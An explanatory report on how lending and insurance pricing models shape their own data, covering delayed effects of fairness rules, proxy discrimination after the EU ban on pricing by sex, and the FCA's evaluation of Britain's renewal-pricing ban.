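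Retraining can also remove the evidence of feedback. In the first three rounds of the lender example, defaults exceed predictions by 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points. An analyst who compares each new model with the latest defaults would conclude that the problem had gone away, even though the charge for risk now causes a quarter of all defaults.

A lender can separate the two kinds of drift by leaving a random group of borrowers on the old prices. Suppose a recession raises the default rate that borrowers would have without a charge for risk from 6% to 9%. After the lender refits its model several times, its quote and its default rate both rise from 8% to 12%. Among borrowers still quoted the old 8%, only 11% default. The recession therefore caused three points of the four-point rise, and the lender's price increase in response caused the other point.

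The group would need about 4,000 borrowers for that one-point difference to be twice its standard error. These borrowers would pay less interest but default less often. If the lender loses 60% of each loan that defaults, keeping them on the old prices would cost it about $180 per $10,000 loan, or $720,000 in all.

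## How fairness rules change prices and behavior over time

A fairness rule changes a lender's later data because it changes who gets a loan. If a regulator makes a lender approve two groups at the same rate, more people in one group will borrow, some of them will default, and the borrowers' credit scores will be different when they next apply. Researchers have mostly studied this in simulations. Some evidence from real markets comes from insurance, where the European Union banned pricing by sex in 2012 and Britain banned higher renewal prices for loyal customers in 2022.

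### When equal approval rates lower a group's scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled one round of lending. A borrower who repays gains points on her credit score, and one who defaults loses points. If ρ is the chance that a borrower repays, her score changes on average by

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the (negative) change from defaulting. Liu and colleagues used +75 and −150 points in their simulation, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds. The scores of rejected applicants stay the same.

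In an invented example, a lender earns $100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $400 on each default, so it breaks even when a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. It has 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Lender's average profit per loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 720 | $50 | +52.5 |
| 75% | 20 | 0 | −$25 | +18.75 |
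| 40% | 60 | 180 | −$200 | −60 |

Without a fairness rule, the lender approves only the applicants in the top row, who make up 20% of group A and 80% of group B. The average score across all of group A rises by 10.5 points.

Now a regulator requires equal approval rates. The lender could cut group B's rate to 20%, but it would lose $27,000 in profit on good loans. Instead, it raises group A's rate to 80%, which costs $8,500. It now lends to 40 people in group A who have a 40% chance of repaying, and 24 of them default. Group A's average score falls by 9.75 points, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

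Some extra lending would have helped group A. Approving the top 40% of the group would have raised its average score by 14.25 points at a cost of $500. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the cutoff that raises the group's scores most within a set limit on lost profit. That requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers.

The harm depends on the group's size. If group A made up 30% of applicants, approving 40% of each group would cost the lender less. Group A's scores would then rise by 14.25 points, and half of the good borrowers in group B would not get a loan.

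Another common rule, equality of opportunity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group's members who would repay. In the example this is slightly worse for group A, because the lender has to approve 86% of the group to reach 90% of those who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that neither rule is always better. They also show that a profit-maximizing lender never causes active harm if it needs a higher repayment chance to break even than borrowers do, as in the example (80% against 67%).

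They then ran the model on real credit scores from 2003 for black and white Americans. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of black applicants. Equality of opportunity raised it by about as much as profit maximization did. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered it. The rules also do harm less often if the lender's scores understate a group's ability to repay, because the lender starts out lending that group too little.

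The scores are real, but the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default are assumptions, and they determine whether a loan is expected to help or harm a borrower. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, any loan with a better than even chance of repayment would raise her expected score.

### Simulations over many rounds

Later models follow borrowers for longer, and their findings on the effects of fairness rules are mixed. In *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (2018), Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro found that requiring equal selection rates can prevent equality between groups that would otherwise have emerged. In other cases the rule restores equality but can leave the groups less qualified. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) also concludes that the same rule can have opposite effects depending on how people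 respond to decisions.

In *FairSense* (2025), She, Biswas and colleagues simulated 768 versions of a lending market to measure which assumptions matter most. They varied the lender's decision rule, its costs, and how far scores move after a repayment or a default. The gap in approval rates between black and white applicants grew by 3.2 percentage points on average, and by at least 10 points in about 17% of the versions.

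The lender's decision rule explained about 76% of the variation in how much the gap grew, while the size of the penalty for a default explained only about 1.4%. The gap widened less under a lender that maximized profit than under one that followed equality of opportunity. But She and colleagues measured only how much the gap grew after the first round. A lender that starts with a wide gap can do well on this measure just by not widening it, so the result doesn't show that profit maximization leads to the smallest gap.

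A fairer policy can also pay for itself. Suppose the lender in the first example considers an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying, just below its cutoff. The loan loses $5 on average. But if he repays, his score rises by 75 points. If every 10 points adds one percentage point to his chance of repaying, that chance rises to 86.5%, and his next loan earns the lender $32.50 on average. If he defaults, the lender refuses him next time. Averaged over both outcomes, the first loan leads to about $26 of later profit, which is more than the $5 it loses.

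*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives conditions for this to happen. If a rule never lowers any group's approval rate, it is enough that disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point would later cost the lender less if they were given a loan than if they were refused. In the paper's simulations with credit scores, policies that put only a small weight on fairness ended up worse for both lender and borrowers than policies that put more weight on it. The comparison covers losses after the scores have changed, so it omits the fairer policy's cost in the first round.

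Valdrighi and colleagues also found that if the lender's loss measures prediction errors, the loss can fall because borrowers have become less creditworthy. The lender in the riskier pool described earlier steered borrowers in the same way, improving its accuracy by causing defaults.

In *Simulating Eutopia*, people apply less after lenders refuse others in their group, a response that most of this work leaves out. The simulation covers 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using census data in which men start out wealthier. Repaid loans make people wealthier, and wealthier groups apply more often. The table shows lenders that had learned to anticipate these responses.

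| Lender's goal | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with equal approval of creditworthy men and women | 7.4 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with equal average wealth | 4.9 | 47 |

The second lender soon met its target, and the rule no longer affected its decisions. Men still applied about four times as often, so they received about four times as many loans per person and grew wealthier. By the end, only 1.8% of women received a loan in each period. The approval rule covered only people who applied, so the lender complied with it while women stopped applying. Other versions of the equal-opportunity rule ended with smaller gaps on average, but their results varied widely between runs.

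Only the lender that aimed for equal wealth closed the gap, and it gave up a third of its profit. However, the simulation assumes that a default costs the borrower nothing, so lending too much can't make anyone poorer, and the harm that Liu and colleagues found can't occur. The researchers also chose how strongly approvals encourage people to apply, rather than estimating it from real applicants.

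A lender may be unable to check whether it follows equality of opportunity, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that if the lender looks only at people it accepted, the gap between groups in approval rates for good borrowers is always zero, because everyone in that sample was approved.

### Car and life insurance without sex

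*Injustice by Generalization* describes how the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two men challenged the law that let insurers charge men more for life insurance than women of the same age and health. The European Court of Justice ruled in their favor in March 2011. According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, the ruling barred insurers from using sex to set individual premiums or benefits in contracts made after December 21, 2012. Older contracts could stay as they were.

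Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) forecast that car insurance would cost 20-year-old women at least 11% more and life insurance would cost 40-year-old women at least about 30% more. Men aged 65 would get about 5% less income from their annuities. The forecasts are based on differences in risk, so they don't show what insurers charged after the ban.

In Chalk and colleagues' simulated data, with claims of $3,000, the pure premium is $697.50 for a 17-year-old man and $382.50 for a 17-year-old woman. If the insurer covers equal numbers of each and can't use sex, it has to charge both $540. The woman pays 41% more than before and the man 23% less. If half of the women then stop driving, the average cost per remaining driver rises to $592.50.

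An insurer can also look for other characteristics that differ between men and women. Just before the ban, the Automobile Association, a British motoring organization, expected discounts for men. It said in a release carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance* (2012) that pricing by occupation or age could lower some women's premiums too. The European Commission suggested driving behavior as an alternative for car insurance. Monitoring how people drive would let an insurer charge a careful young man less than a reckless young woman. But US insurers also introduced monitoring without such a ban, so its spread in Europe wouldn't prove that the ruling caused it.

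### Why deleting a trait leaves proxies

Suppose 80% of young men and 20% of young women drive sports cars, and the type of car has no effect on claims. An insurer that deletes sex from its data and refits its model will find that sports-car drivers cost more to insure, because most of them are men. It charges sports-car drivers $634.50 and everyone else $445.50.

Men now pay an average of $597 and women $483, so just over a third of the original difference remains. A woman with a sports car pays $252 more than her expected claims. The car is a proxy, a neutral characteristic that stands in for the one the insurer may not use. If the model can predict a driver's sex more accurately from other characteristics, such as occupation, more of the original difference returns.

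A formula makes the problem clearer. Let Y be a customer's claims, x the characteristics the insurer may use, and g the protected trait. A model fitted without g estimates

E[Y | x] = Σ P(g | x) E[Y | x, g],

with the sum taken over the groups. The weight P(g | x) is the probability that a customer with these characteristics belongs to group g, so the price depends on an implicit guess about the trait.

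One correction is to include the trait when fitting the model and then use the same weights for everybody when setting prices:

price(x) = Σ P(g) E[Y | x, g].

In the example, the model learns that sex affects claims and the car doesn't. The insurer then averages the male and female predictions and charges everyone $540, whatever they drive. This removes the effect of the proxy, but it doesn't guarantee that men and women pay the same on average. If men drove more miles and mileage itself raised claims, men would still pay more.

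The correction requires data on the protected trait. Insurers usually know a customer's sex but often don't know their race. They or a regulator can estimate race from names and addresses, but Huang's *When algorithms set your premium* reports research showing that a common method biases the results of fairness tests.

### Testing for proxies, and the case of credit scores

Huang describes a June 2026 workshop where researchers and regulators discussed how to test insurance prices. They distinguished proxy discrimination from disproportionate impact, which occurs when a protected group pays more or less on average after allowing for risk. A test that detects one of these problems can fail to detect the other.

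Comparing premiums with claims doesn't reveal a proxy. In the sports-car example, sports-car drivers do cost $634.50 on average, so the insurer's records support its prices. A better test is to add the protected trait to the claims model and see whether the suspected proxy still predicts claims. In this example, the $189 difference between the two types of car would disappear once the model included sex.

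Credit scores are disputed in US insurance because they predict claims but may also act as a proxy for race. Philip Barlow of the District of Columbia's insurance department told the workshop that his office had wanted to ban them but became less sure after it got claims data from insurers and found that the claims matched the premiums. That match is good evidence that the scores predict claims, but it would also appear if the scores were a proxy for race. Barlow thought insurers could explain the statistics behind their models but not always why the relationship makes sense.

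A ban on credit scores could also lead insurers to give more weight to related characteristics, just as removing sex from a pricing model shifts weight to the type of car. A regulator would therefore need to compare premiums before and after a ban and identify the factors that replaced the score.

The choice of test can determine whether an audit finds discrimination. According to Huang, standard audit methods flagged none of 34 car insurers in Illinois for proxy discrimination, while corrected methods found statistically significant evidence against all 34. Sixteen of them also exceeded a threshold for a substantial effect. The count of 16 is more informative, because with enough policies even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

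Insurers can also game an audit. One common audit tool, the partial dependence plot, changes a single characteristic for every customer in the data and records the average predicted price. This creates impossible customers, such as a 17-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. Giles Hooker of the Wharton School showed that a firm can adjust its model's predictions for these customers until the plot looks fair, without changing what any real customer pays.

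### How renewal models found loyal customers

Insurers can also charge customers with the same risk different prices. Many British home and car insurers did this through price walking, which meant offering new customers a low price and raising it at each renewal.

Records from earlier renewals helped them do this. Suppose an insurer has 100 new customers, half of whom compare prices every year. Whenever the price rises, 80% of the comparers and 10% of the others leave.

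| Renewal | Customers before it | Share who leave |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 45% |
| Second | 55 | 23% |
| Third | 42.5 | 13% |

Most customers who compare prices have already left, so a model fitted to the insurer's records correctly predicts that long-standing customers rarely leave, even though no one has become more loyal. If the insurer maximizes profit, it raises long-standing customers' prices more. It can then use the profit it expects from later renewals to offer new customers a price below cost.

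The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, found that about six million customers were paying extra because they didn't shop around. They could have saved around £1.2 billion a year by paying the average premium for their risk, according to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*. Mondaq (2019) associates high prices with characteristics including automatic renewal, strong brand preference and little knowledge of insurance. In home insurance, some potentially vulnerable customers also paid more.

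Since January 1, 2022, insurers may not charge customers more to renew home or car cover than they would charge an equivalent new customer. They must also make it easy to cancel automatic renewal. They can still charge according to risk, and the rule doesn't cap the price of new policies.

### What happened after the British ban

In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) assessed the ban for the FCA. Their sample covered about 10% of customers from 16 home insurers and 13 car insurers, from 2019 to early 2024.

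| Average price | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 |
| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 |
| Car, new customers | £458 | £569 |
| Car, existing customers | £437 | £460 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers fell from £95 to £49. In car insurance it grew from £21 to £109, which the FCA also considers a success because long-standing car customers are safer on average and so should pay less than new ones. Before the ban they paid almost as much, and insurers made a larger profit on them. After the ban, expected profit margins rose much less with customer tenure.

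Inflation and the pandemic also affected these prices, so the table can't show what the ban did to the overall level. The ban covered every insurer at once, which left no untreated group to compare with. Chan and colleagues at the FCA instead compared groups of policies that had used price walking to different degrees. For each group, they estimated w, the average rise in the profit margin for each extra year a customer stayed. In simplified form, they then fitted

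price = group effect + time effect + β × w × (1 after the ban, 0 before).

If the ban lowered prices, β should be negative, because groups with more price walking had more to change. Before the ban, average prices moved in parallel in groups with more and less price walking, which supports comparing them.

The ban lowered car premiums by an estimated £6.63 per policy (range £0.68 to £12.59), a little over 1% of the average price. Over ten years, this reduction would save drivers about £1.6 billion, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast. The evaluation found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

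The method can detect only effects that vary with past price walking. If the ban weakened or strengthened competition across the whole market and changed every insurer's prices by the same amount, that change would appear in the model as part of the time effect. The evaluation also couldn't show who gained. Some long-standing customers were vulnerable and found it hard to shop around, but others were wealthy and didn't bother. Some of the bargain hunters who lost their introductory deals may have been poor.

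As the FCA had expected, newer customers became more likely to leave their insurer and long-standing customers less likely to. When insurers build the next renewal model, they can no longer use the customers who stay to infer how large an increase people will tolerate in the way they could when prices rose every year.

Insurers may have found ways around the rule. Chan and colleagues describe "brand cycling", in which a firm launches a brand at a low price, attracts customers, and then raises the price for both new and existing customers. New customers go to the firm's next cheap brand, while loyal ones stay and pay more. The firm can therefore keep much of the old price gap between new and loyal customers, even though each brand treats both groups equally. A firm can also sell new customers a cheaper basic version of a policy and leave existing customers on the older version.

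The number of basic car policies on the comparison site Go.Compare nearly tripled after the ban, although rising living costs may also have increased demand for them. In the FCA's sample, insurers did not generally remove features from policies. But the compulsory excess (the British term for a deductible) on car insurance went up, so drivers now pay more of each loss.

Huang's *The Price of Loyalty* reports that about 20 US states have banned price optimization in personal insurance, such as car and home cover, since 2015, and that EIOPA recommended in 2023 that EU countries stop price walking that isn't justified by risk. One objection is that a strict ban is hard to define, because insurers have always used judgment about which customers to attract, for example by offering discounts to young people.

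Rules on price optimization and rules on protected traits can affect each other. If men and women must pay the same price but women have fewer claims, the insurer earns a higher margin on women. If women also shop around less, equal prices may hide that the insurer charges them more per dollar of risk.

### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. It doesn't put car or home insurance in this category. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its provider will also have to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for these uses until December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital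 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the ban on pricing by sex.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Federal regulators long applied both ideas to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop disparate impact from its rules under that act. A lender that ignores race but uses a proxy for it would then face less risk of federal enforcement, unless regulators could show intent.

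US states regulate their own insurance markets. In 2021, Colorado passed a law that forbids insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex or other protected traits. Its detailed rules first covered life insurance and later car and health insurance. At the June 2026 workshop, Kevin Werbach of Wharton described federal efforts to regulate fairness in AI as effectively dead for now, and suggested that audits in states such as Colorado and New York might last longer. The effect of those audits would depend largely on which test they use, because one test finds none of 34 insurers at fault and another finds all of them at fault.

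### Risk-based prices or pooling

The actuarial case for risk-based prices rests partly on incentives. A discount for automatic brakes encourages drivers to install them, and high premiums in wildfire zones discourage people from building there. Accurate prices also protect insurers from adverse selection. Benjamin Keys of Wharton told the workshop that sophisticated insurers were picking the safest homes in wildfire zones and leaving their competitors with the riskier ones.

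The incentive argument is weaker for traits that people can't change. Charging a 17-year-old man more can't change his sex, though it may lead him to drive less or not at all. Pooling spreads the cost of such traits across everyone. In the earlier example, it costs each young woman $157.50 a year and saves each young man the same amount. People who favor pooling think this is worth paying to avoid judging a careful young man by the average for his sex, but a young woman may ask why she should pay for other people's accidents.

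Whether pooling lasts depends on customers' alternatives. If one insurer ignores sex when setting prices and its competitors don't, it loses its young female customers. A ban that covers every insurer prevents this, unless competitors can use proxies for sex to attract the same women. Compulsory car insurance also stops people from dropping their cover while they keep driving. Life insurance is usually voluntary, so women who face a 30% increase can buy less of it, which makes a spiral like the one at Harvard more likely.

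Regulators can also separate the two aims. They could let insurers charge more for homes in wildfire zones, so that people still have a reason to build elsewhere, and use public money to help poorer households that already live there. When the workshop's organizers asked the audience how to respond to unaffordable insurance, most of them favored either risk-based premiums or sharing the cost between insurers and the public.
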